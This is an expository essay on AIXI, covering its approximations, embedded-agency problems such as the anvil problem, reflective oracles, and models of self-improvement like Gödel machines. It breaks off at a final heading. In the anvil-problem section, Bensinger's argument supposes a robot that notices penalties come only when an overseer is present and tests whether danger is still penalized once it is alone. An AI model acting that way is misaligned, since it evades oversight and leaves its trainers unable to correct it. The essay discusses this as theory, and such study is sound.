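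Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best still possible. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can have this guarantee across all computable environments for margins below 1/4. For a margin of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires AIQI to look 986 steps ahead, use at least 1,445 predictors, and act at random no more than once in 20,000 steps.

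The guarantee covers only reward that is still possible, so AIQI meets it even after a random move has made all later reward impossible. The same is true of the Thompson sampler discussed earlier.

The proof also assumes what Kim and Lee call a grain of truth, meaning that the predictors include the correct hypothesis about the rewards that follow AIQI's actions. This condition is circular because those actions depend on the predictors. An idealised device called a reflective oracle can satisfy it, but no program can compute one, so the AIQI in the theorem cannot be run as a program. The theorem does not cover Kim and Lee's working version, which uses context tree weighting, as the Monte Carlo agent does.

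### Neural networks as universal predictors

Prediction is the other part of AIXI that takes a lot of computation, and training may be able to replace much of that too. Suppose we draw sequences from the four programs in the earlier table, choosing each program with probability equal to its initial share of the weight, and train a network to predict the next bit. Of the sequences that start with 0, 1, 0, four fifths continue with a 1. The network's average loss is lowest if it gives 1 a probability of 4/5 at that point, which matches Bayes' rule. The trained network does not have to list the programs or update their weights, because the equivalent computation happened during training. Researchers call this amortised Bayesian inference.

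In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the idea to a universal Turing machine. According to Li and Teng, the group trained networks on the output of programs with limited lengths and running times. Relaxing those limits and using larger networks and more training data could lead towards universal prediction, provided that training still finds good predictors.

Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) connect this to large language models in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review in the journal *Entropy*. These models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous and varied collection of text. They argue that predicting this text well implicitly requires algorithmic compression and the same kind of amortised inference.

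This would explain why a model trained only to predict can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its input. But language models are trained on human writing, not on the output of random programs. Even a perfectly trained one would be Bayes-optimal for the sources in its training data, which may be weighted very differently than in the universal prior.

Solomonoff's theorem does not automatically cover trained networks either. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) stresses that his predictor and a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, are not mathematically equivalent in general. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) relates the weights of Transformers to programs for Turing machines, and uses this link to define training objectives whose best solutions approach optimal compression as resources grow. However,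 training is not guaranteed to find these solutions.

### Prediction with limited time

The universal predictor can use a short program no matter how slow it is, which no real predictor can do. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that expands a short secret key into a long string of bits that look random. If the generator and key together take 1,000 bits to describe, the universal predictor's total squared error is at most about 347, however long the string is. A predictor that cannot break the generator can do no better than assign each bit a probability of one half. Its squared error is then 0.25 per bit, or 250,000 over a million bits.

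Hutter gives a similar example with RSA, a widely used cipher. AIXI needs very little information to decode an RSA message, because a short program can compute the private key from the public one. But that program is extremely slow, and AIXI's definition ignores running time.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how efficient prediction would be possible if a program could efficiently estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit. Such a program could also distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from truly random bits, so if secure generators exist, no efficient program can reliably estimate this complexity.

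Another approach is to penalise running time in the prior. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, roughly halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. A hypothesis that needs 10⁶⁰ steps to simulate a universe would be penalised as if it were about 200 bits longer, which would weaken the manipulators in Christiano's argument. But the true explanation of the data may also be slow to compute, and the speed prior would penalise it in the same way.

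In January 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Among all models that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of that model is the data's "epiplexity", and the remaining bits count as noise for this observer. A pseudorandom string has low Kolmogorov complexity, but the best model within the time limit treats it as coin flips, so it has almost no epiplexity.

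A short program can define perfect chess, so once AIXI knew the rules, it would learn almost nothing from records of perfect games, though a player with limited time could learn a great deal from them.

Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto argued in October 2025 that time is the most important resource for AI agents. In their view, experience is valuable because it shortens the search for solutions to new problems. With enough computing power, a system could solve each problem by brute force without learning anything that would make the next one easier. AIXItl comes close to doing this, since it reruns every eligible program at each step. More computing power can therefore bring a system's results closer to AIXI's without making it better at learning.

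### Do different approximations behave alike before the limit?

A program that approaches AIXI's choices as it computes for longer does not, in general, have to come close to them in any practical amount of time. Any such program can be changed to answer "A" for its first 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps of computation. The changed program still approaches the same limit, but on any physical computer it would always answer "A".

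Real approximations are less perverse, and on simple tasks they often behave alike. Veness and colleagues compared their planner with a cruder one that judges each action by averaging the results of random play after it. Both planners used the same learning method, horizon and number of simulations. In six of the eight games, their average rewards differed by no more than 0.03. In Extended Tiger, however, the original planner averaged 3.97 and the cruder one −0.97, close to the −1 an agent would average by listening for ever. Standing up looks dangerous to an agent that expects to act at random afterwards, because a random action may open the tiger's door.

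Kim and Lee compared working versions of AIQI and Monte Carlo AIXI on three of these games. With the same limited running time, AIQI did better in all three because it spent none of that time on planning. The Monte Carlo agent can reach optimal play but needs orders of magnitude more computation.

More data does not always remove such differences. A long record of the two-move game might come from players who opened with X or Y at random, but followed Y with a second Y only one time in ten. AIXI would learn the rules from this record and play Y twice. AIQI would learn that opening with Y had earned 0.1 on average and opening with X 0.3, so it would open with X. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases of this kind, AIQI stays well short of the best policy however long the record is. AIQI could correct the mistake only by playing the game itself and opening with Y in one of its random moves.

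## What goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts in?

Every approximation of AIXI has to run on a machine that can overheat, lose power or break, but AIXI's equation does not include this machine. The agent and its environment exchange only actions and percepts, so no event in the environment can change how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

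AIXI is defined as separate from the world it acts on, an assumption critics call dualism. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can consider every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she can study herself, improve herself or come to harm. Demski and Garrabrant consider AIXI a good theory of agents like Alexei and think nobody yet has one for embedded agents like Emmy.

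### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs. No program can compute all of AIXI's choices, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of AIXI. AIXItl is a program, but it takes far longer to choose an action than any program it considers, so it cannot consider a copy of itself either.

AIXI can still learn about damage to anything that lies between its choices and their effects, because a hypothesis can predict the results of such damage without containing the whole agent. Suppose a robot can move its left arm or its right arm, and at step 500 a fault swaps the wires that control them. "From step 500 on, move the left arm when the signal is 'right', and the reverse" is a short program. It has positive weight from the start, and AIXI would come to believe it soon after the fault.

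Damage to the robot's ability to choose is different, because AIXI's equation takes a maximum at every future step. When AIXI evaluates a plan, it therefore assumes that it will keep choosing the best action until the end of its life. Suppose a blow to the processor would make the robot press one of two buttons at random from then on, one worth 1 and the other 0. The robot would average 0.5 a step, but AIXI expects 1 because it assumes it will keep pressing the better button. It would get the right average from a hypothesis in which the environment replaces each press with a random one after the blow. That hypothesis is also computable, but AIXI may have little reason to give it much weight before a blow has landed.

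### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, predicted that AIXI and AIXItl "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" to see what happens. According to *Anvil Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, he reasoned that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

AIXI experiments only where it expects useful information, though Yudkowsky's wording makes it sound curious for its own sake. The danger is that it might suspect some reward in the experiment and give too little weight to the chance of destruction. In the earlier example with three environments, dropping the anvil would be action B, which ends all reward in environment 3. An agent with a thousand steps to live avoids B only if environment 3 has a weight of about a quarter or more. If adding "and then zeros for ever" makes the program for environment 3 ten bits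 longer than the other two, environment 3 has a weight below a thousandth, and AIXI tries B. The dispute is over whether anything in AIXI's history could raise that weight in time.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that little could fix this problem. The post is a dialogue between Bensinger, who draws on Yudkowsky's arguments, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia first proposes giving the agent more data, by having a scanner report the states of AIXItl's transistors so that the agent learns how its hardware works. Bensinger answers that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still plan as if its future choices did not depend on the hardware.

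Xia then proposes training the agent to avoid danger. Hutter had suggested that a person might watch the agent and reward its good decisions, and this person could lower the reward whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Xia argues that a universal predictor generalises very well, so after eight such dangers it should recognise a ninth.

Bensinger has several objections to using penalties to teach a robot to avoid danger. A robot that rescues climbers cannot always keep away from cliffs. It also learns only what its trainers consider dangerous, which leaves out hazards they have not thought of. Small penalties near the edge do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, so the robot would have to expect a penalty for falling about as large as all the reward it could still earn. It may also notice that penalties come only when somebody's hand is near the button, so if it reasons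 as a good Bayesian, it has reason to test whether the edge is still penalized once it is alone.

Bensinger thinks changing the hypotheses works no better. Designers could delete every program in which reward continues after the robot's death, but they would have to list in advance every series of camera images that might come just before the death. They could also add programs that halt, but a program that reproduces the whole history and then halts is longer than one that reproduces it and continues, so it gets less weight. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 a universal predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a robot's experience on the way to a cliff looks nothing like a countdown, and that someone whose toaster has burned them in implausible ways all morning does not conclude that the universe will end if they use it again.

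Designers would not need to add death to AIXI's hypotheses, because its mixture already includes programs that stop producing percepts (the missing probability discussed earlier). But Bensinger's point about the weight of these programs still holds. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero while it survives, which supports his point.

Bensinger would prefer an agent that looks for the simplest lawful universe in which its data would be likely to arise, rather than the shortest program that prints the data. The agent would also have revisable "bridge" hypotheses about how its experiences correspond to physical states. He had no formula for this, and he granted that the idea might have flaws nobody could see yet. He also wrote in the comments that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually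 arrived at one.

One comment on *The Problem with AIXI* describes how AIXI might get evidence about its own destruction without being destroyed. Suppose AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data. Whenever a machine breaks, AIXI stops receiving anything from that place, and its actions there stop having effects. After losing four machines out of five, it has experienced something very much like a countdown to losing the last one. This works only if its designers can accept losing some machines.

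### Learning from overridden actions

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people believed for centuries in an immaterial soul and mostly looked after their bodies anyway. One reply is that pain warns people of harm, and those who cannot feel it do injure themselves badly. Designers could imitate pain by lowering a robot's reward whenever a sensor registers damage.

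Cole Wyeth disagreed with Hutter about the anvil for some time, until they found that they were using different definitions of AIXI. The usual definition does not specify what AIXI does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Suppose engineers hold a magnet near the robot's processor. According to the equation, the best action is to move the left arm, but the disturbed processor sends a signal that moves the right arm instead.

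In the most direct extension of AIXI, the history now contains the action "right", followed by an image of the right arm moving. Hypotheses take the action as given, and any sensible one predicts that image, so AIXI learns nothing about magnets. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a game for a while and then getting the controller back, since the friend's bad choices are no evidence about the rules of the game.

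Wyeth proposed a version of AIXI that ignores the recorded actions. At each step it uses the percepts to work out what AIXI would have done at every earlier step, and treats those actions as the inputs. If a magnet near the processor swaps the signals, the history then contains "left" followed by an image of the right arm moving. This counts against hypotheses in which signals always take effect, and in favour of those in which a magnet can swap them. An agent that has learned this about its processor has reason to expect that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions. In the earlier example, this raises the weight of environment 3 before the agent has tried B.

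Wyeth also proved that if the hardware alters this agent's actions by any computable rule, the agent gets the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would get in an environment with that rule built in. It therefore handles such interference as well as AIXI handles any other feature of its surroundings.

The proof does not cover the step from magnets to anvils. That step requires engineers to first tamper with the robot without destroying it, and the simplest explanation of their tampering must also apply to anvils. A real approximation of AIXI also could not work out exactly what AIXI would have done. If its computing power increased, it might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference.

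### Two games that depend on the agent's workings

Wyeth's agent can learn that something is altering its actions, but it cannot alter its own program. In 2014 Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described two games in which an agent with this limitation loses reward. Both games involve two robots, Rob and Omega.

The Precommitment game takes place on a grid of two cells and lasts five steps. Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying at the end. Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if it can see that Rob is certain to keep the bargain. It cannot afford to simulate Rob's whole program, so it looks only at the first eight registers of Rob's memory. They must contain a simple program that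 drops Rob's cargo on the next turn and does nothing else. Rob can win the $100 as follows:

1. Move to the right cell.
2. Put the required program in the first eight registers.
3. Drop the $1 while Omega drops the $100.
4. Run its other instructions again and pick up the $100.
5. Return to the left cell.

A short fixed list of instructions can do this, but AIXItl cannot, no matter how large it is or how often it plays. It controls only the register that holds its next action. The other registers hold AIXItl itself, which runs the same program at every step, so Omega never finds what it is looking for. AIXItl could win if it were outside the game and wrote Rob's program, because the program would be one of its actions. Inside the game, it loses because the result depends on its own code, which it doesn't control. The claim that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its length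 and time limits therefore holds only if AIXItl is outside the environment.

The HeatingUp game does not require anyone to read the agent's code. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect. The payoffs are as follows, with Rob's first:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Rob exploits | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rob can only work out how to exploit Omega by running a long computation, which gives off heat. Omega measures Rob's temperature and defects if it rises. A robot that understands this avoids long computations, cooperates and gets a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, whichever action it chooses, so it always heats up and always gets a payoff of 1. It also can't discover its mistake, because the simple hypothesis "Omega always defects" fits everything it will ever see.

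Soares designed the Precommitment game to show the failure clearly, not to be realistic. Wyeth replies that such situations almost never occur in practice, and that people would do no better in them. If a doctor agreed to cure a patient only when a brain scan showed a particular pattern, most patients could not produce it. They could only direct their attention to one kind of thought or another. Wyeth suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability, by letting it use some of its actions to choose which computations to run next.

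This reply is stronger against the first game than against the second. Few agents will have to arrange their memory for an inspector, but every physical agent needs time and energy to compute. A battery-powered robot faces a mild form of HeatingUp, since thinking uses charge that it also needs for moving. AIXItl could learn that its battery runs down, but it could not decide to think less.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed the boundary between agent and environment in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its environment. The Precommitment game is then an ordinary problem of finding the bits that lead to the most reward. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

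### What happens when the agent predicts its own actions

A less drastic change is to let the agent's hypotheses cover its own actions as well as its percepts, but this creates a difficulty that AIXI avoids by treating actions as inputs. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with an agent that wants only money and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability zero. The expected reward given that it takes the $10 is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero.

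An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0", and otherwise takes the $10. If it found a proof, it would take the $5 and get 5. The claim about the $10 would also count as true, because in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, this means the agent can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

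Demski and Garrabrant add that a little uncertainty does not always help. An agent might be almost sure it will take the left-hand path and believe it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right then looks terrible, because the agent imagines doing it with damaged circuits.

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it assumes the action comes next and calculates which percepts would probably follow. Hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight, so joint AIXI treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

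Many researchers had assumed that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail in an environment that returns the agent's action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. AIXI soon learns this rule whatever actions it takes, because "return the input" is a very short program. But Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown in 2011 that the universal predictor can fail to learn such a pattern. In some sequences, every second bit repeats the one before it, but the predictor's probability for the repeated bit keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1. If the agent's actions follow one of these sequences, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the environment is copying them.

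The pattern is harder for joint AIXI because its hypotheses must account for the actions as well as the copying. Actions chosen by coin flips would cause no trouble, since "flip a coin, then repeat the result" is one of joint AIXI's hypotheses. The action sequences that cause trouble are incomputable, and someone would have to construct them to defeat the predictor.

Wyeth and Hutter allow for such adversarial actions because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not among its own hypotheses, so nothing guarantees that it can predict itself. But the agent would choose its own actions and might never choose such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would behave badly in any reasonable environment. An agent can also predict poorly and still choose well. If it gives a probability of only 0.75 to being rewarded after sending 1, and almost none to being rewarded after sending 0,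 it would still prefer to send 1.

The failure disappears with normalisation, the rescaling that Solomonoff proposed for missing probability. Suppose programs with three quarters of the weight predict the repeated bit, programs with almost no weight predict the other bit, and the rest never produce another bit. Rescaling raises the repeated bit's probability from 0.75 to almost 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this change, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The original predictor's error is therefore to expect the sequence to break off, not to expect the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, though this is still open, and the theorem does not limit how long learning takes.

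Two variants keep more of AIXI's guarantees. The first, like Self-AIXI, assumes that the agent's policy and its environment are independent. Actions then carry no information about the environment, and the agent's beliefs about percepts are essentially those of AIXI. The second keeps the joint hypotheses but reweights them only by how well they predicted the percepts. Its total prediction loss exceeds that of AIXI's mixture by at most a fixed amount, so it does learn the copying environment.

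### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI still does not appear among its own hypotheses, and adding it to them does not work. Suppose two agents are trying to predict each other, and we add the first agent's best policy to the second agent's hypotheses. This changes the second agent's beliefs, and so perhaps its best policy, which we then have to add to the first agent's hypotheses. That changes the first agent's best policy, and so on without end. To avoid this, we need a class of policies that already contains the best policies for agents whose hypotheses come from that class. The proof about AIQI also required this "grain of truth" condition.

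Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle in 2015 as a way around this problem. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines a question as a program, a history and a threshold, such as one half. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program's probability of producing a 1 is above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

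Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of producing a 1 is above one half, then produces a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is false, because "yes" makes the program always produce a 0 and "no" makes it always produce a 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program produces a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the case where random answers are allowed.

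The oracle also handles programs that never produce an answer. It divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so the probabilities always sum to one. A predictor built with such an oracle can appear among its own hypotheses, and Kusum uses this to show that the predictor learns partial patterns like the one that defeats joint AIXI.

The proof compares the predictor with a hybrid that repeats the previous bit at every second position and uses the predictor's own probabilities everywhere else. No ordinary program can compute the original universal predictor's forecasts, so its hypotheses may not include such a hybrid, but the hypotheses of the predictor with the oracle always do. The length of the hybrid's description then limits its total advantage. If the description is 20 bits long, the predictor can give the repeated bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, however an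 adversary chooses the other bits. Kusum also proves a version for patterns that involve chance, the case that Wyeth and Hutter had left open for normalisation.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used the oracle in 2015 to build a reflective version of AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments containing other agents of the same kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when such agents play against each other. Its class of policies contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for every reasonable prior over the class, which solves the grain of truth problem.

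Matching pennies shows why this is difficult. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If either player's choices followed a fixed pattern, the other could learn it and win every round. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player could improve on by changing policy alone, is for both to show heads half the time at random. An agent that maximises expected reward has no built-in reason to randomise. But Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players with beliefs of this kind come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in known games repeated without end. Versions that use Thompson sampling do so even if the players don't know the game.

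The players need to use the same oracle, because more than one oracle can be consistent. Suppose two programs each query an oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to produce a 1, then produce a 1 if the answer is "yes" and a 0 if it is "no". An oracle that answers "yes" to both programs is correct, and so is one that answers "no" to both, because the programs produce whatever the oracle predicts. But an agent using one of these oracles could wrongly predict an agent using the other. Nobody has yet found a standard oracle to use.

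Reflective oracles are not computable, but some are limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI for this reason. In their view, its serious limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power. It cannot represent the difference between a short calculation and a long one, so the HeatingUp game is as much of a problem for it as before. It is also unclear how the model applies to an agent that improves its own program.

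### When the other player is like oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further in treating the agent as part of the world. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent's behaviour, including how it learns, and everything around it. The agent uses the same hypothesis to predict both its percepts and its actions. Such a hypothesis can include a blow to the processor that makes the agent press buttons at random afterwards. An agent that values its plans by its predicted behaviour, rather than by the best possible behaviour, could then arrive at the correct value of 0.5 per step. Like AIXI, it would still need evidence before giving that hypothesis much weight.

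Meulemans and colleagues focus on agents that resemble one another, for example because they are copies of the same AI model. The universal prior gives more weight to universes with such similarities. Suppose an agent's program takes 100 bits to describe. A universe with two copies of it might take 110 bits, because an instruction to repeat the program is short. A universe with one copy and a particular unrelated 100-bit program takes about 200 bits. The universe with two copies therefore starts with 2⁹⁰ times the weight of the other.

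How similar two players are changes what each should expect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates or defects. Suppose both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. AIXI's estimate q of the chance that the other player cooperates does not depend on its own choice. It expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, which is always more, so it defects. An embedded agent may instead believe that a similar player has probability p of making the same choice it does. It then expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates if p is above 5/7. If p is 0.9, for example, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

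The same kind of reasoning misled the agent in the earlier example, which took its own choice of B as evidence that B would bring a reward. Meulemans and colleagues defend this reasoning for similar agents, arguing that the connection between their choices is real. Two exact copies in identical situations will either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting brings a higher reward whatever the other does. For agents that are only somewhat alike, much depends on whether the similarity extends to this decision.

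Under the grain of truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no agent takes. An agent that cooperates with a constant defector will see the defections and learn from them, but two agents that always defect may both wrongly believe that cooperating would be met with defection, and they will never see evidence against it. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

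To meet the grain of truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues constructed the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This predictor can reason consistently about universes in which other agents use the same predictor. They prove that it exists, but not that it is practical to run. The agent weighs a class of hypotheses that includes every computable universe, and its deliberation uses no time or energy in any of them. It can therefore predict that a copy of itself will cooperate, but the theory does not cover an agent that has to stop calculating before the other player detects the heat from its computation.

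## What does AIXI say about how intelligence grows?

An agent that has to stop calculating before it finds the best action can improve in two ways. It can learn more about its environment, or it can get better at learning and planning, perhaps by finding a faster method or moving to a faster computer. AIXI can improve only by learning more about its environment. A better method or more computing power would not change what it does.

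### Learning more and learning better

In the two-environment example, an agent that tries B first expects a reward of 1/3 at the first step and 2/3 at every later step. Its expected reward doubles because it knows more, but it chooses its actions by the same rule throughout.

People also improve in the second way. A student who memorises French verbs knows more French, while a student who discovers a better way of memorising learns later subjects faster. AIXI could learn French, but no study technique would help it learn more from a lesson, because no other decision rule has a higher expected reward under its prior.

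Researchers are particularly interested in the second kind of improvement because an AI system that is good at AI research could help build a better system, which would be better still at AI research. This is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is the extreme case, in which the process quickly takes AI far beyond human level.

Nate Soares argued in 2014 that AIXI lacks the tools for studying an intelligence explosion. An agent going through one must be able to acquire new computing resources and drastically change its own architecture while keeping its goals stable. AIXI assumes that it will always be AIXI, so it cannot represent such changes. Soares added that connecting its output to its own source code would not help much, because the result would no longer be AIXI. Mathematicians can prove that AIXI's predictions improve with data, but they cannot be sure that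 an agent that rewrites its own code will still have a model of its environment.

Cole Wyeth agrees that AIXI does not model self-improvement, but he does not consider this a fault, because AIXI specifies optimal behaviour and an optimal agent has no need to improve itself. He suggests that self-improvement may be a way to turn a weak approximation of AIXI into a better one. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives up on applying AIXI's theory directly to agents with limited computing power. AIXI would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. Wyeth tried to design a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that there is little of interest to say about this arrangement because AIXI has so much computing power.

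Soares and Wyeth therefore agree about what the model contains. Wyeth's defence is sound if the question is how the best possible agent would act. It doesn't help explain how a system becomes more intelligent, because every system that could do so falls short of AIXI and has something to gain from changing itself.

### One ceiling, many paths

AIXI does provide a ceiling, the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. A ceiling alone does not determine how fast anything approaches it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one number C measures a system's capability, that the ceiling is 1,000, and that growth follows the logistic equation

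dC/dt = r · C · (1 − C/1,000).

C grows nearly exponentially at first, at a rate of r a year, then slows as it nears the ceiling, so the curve is S-shaped. A system that starts at C₀ reaches half the ceiling after ln((1,000 − C₀)/C₀)/r years.

| Starting capability | Rate per year | Years to half the ceiling | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 69 | 1,000 |

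The ceiling is the same in every row, but the time to get halfway there varies by a factor of fifteen. Every system in the example also approaches the ceiling, but a ceiling of 1,000 is equally consistent with a system that stops improving at 10.

### Speed and intelligence

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, discusses the technological singularity, the idea that technology might speed up its own progress without limit. He quotes a short version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which assumes that computers double in speed with every two years of research. Once AI systems do the research, two years of their work takes one year on computers that are twice as fast, then six months, then three. Because the intervals keep halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, including the first two. Hutter expects physical limits to prevent infinitely many doublings, but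 he notes that today's computers are very far from those limits.

Speed grows without limit in this argument, and Hutter asks whether intelligence must grow with it. He imagines a society of software agents living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the agents and their world equally, the only change they notice is that the universe outside seems to slow down. If the extra power goes into simulating more agents, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions. If computing power stays fixed, he considers an intelligence explosion implausible even with better algorithms.

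Human observers outside would at first see the agents' activity speed up. They could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, and eventually their recording equipment could no longer keep up. The agents would also have reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter therefore doubts that outsiders could recognise an intelligence explosion.

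Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation, which should lead to better decisions. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information for each action but less time to think about it. Hutter suspects that both benefits have limits, because an agent can conclude only so much from limited information, and a limited computer can use only so much information.

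He then turns to the upper bound. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to find, so nobody can play more intelligently than a competent child. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but programs can only get closer to it. Suppose that perfect chess counts as 1 and that a program's intelligence I equals the time t, in years. It rises steadily to 1 and stops. But one could also measure the program by 1/(1 − I):

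| Time in years | I | 1/(1 − I) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The second scale goes to infinity within the year, even though the program and its games are the same. Hutter finds the first scale more natural for chess but leaves the question open for intelligence in general. The Legg–Hutter score is bounded, which seems to rule out an explosion, but in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in score might decide which ones survive. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top of the scale, but he cannot rule it out.

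The shape of the growth curve therefore depends partly on the choice of units. The Legg–Hutter score has its own units, but its definition doesn't establish whether equal increases in score have equal effects on the world. Hutter expects that agents with less computing power than AIXI would probably try to improve themselves, since this would bring them more reward. That is an informal guess about approximations of AIXI, which he doesn't derive from AIXI's equation.

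### A program that rewrites itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes another mathematical model, which does include self-change. The model is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. One of its two initial components deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning program, and the other searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the rewards, the resources that computation uses and whatever they know about the environment.

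The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected reward than keeping the current one. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may have a different proof searcher, or none.

"Leaving the current program in place" includes continuing to search, so the machine does not always adopt the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and collects 1 unit of reward an hour. A rewrite that deletes the proof searcher would raise this to 2 an hour, for a total of 2,000. But if the current program would find a rewrite that yields 3 an hour after another 100 hours, leaving it in place gives 100 + (900 × 3) = 2,800. It is then false that the first rewrite is better, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it is. Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal for this reason, given its axioms and its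 initial method of searching.

AIXItl runs through every short program at every step for as long as it exists. A Gödel machine that started with AIXItl as a component could replace it with something faster, provided it could prove that the replacement was worthwhile.

That condition is also the model's main limitation. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine must therefore ignore some real improvements even if it has unlimited time, and with limited time it must also ignore those whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because humans cannot do much either when nobody can prove a change is useful.

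Trial and error matters more than this reply implies. AI researchers rarely prove that a new training method is better. They try it on a small model and keep it if the results improve. A Gödel machine could use such evidence only if its axioms stated how test results bear on future reward, and someone would have to get those axioms right in advance. The Gödel machine model also doesn't predict how fast the machine would improve, because finding the first useful proof might take a second, or it might take longer than the machine will last.

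### What a forecast of growth has to add

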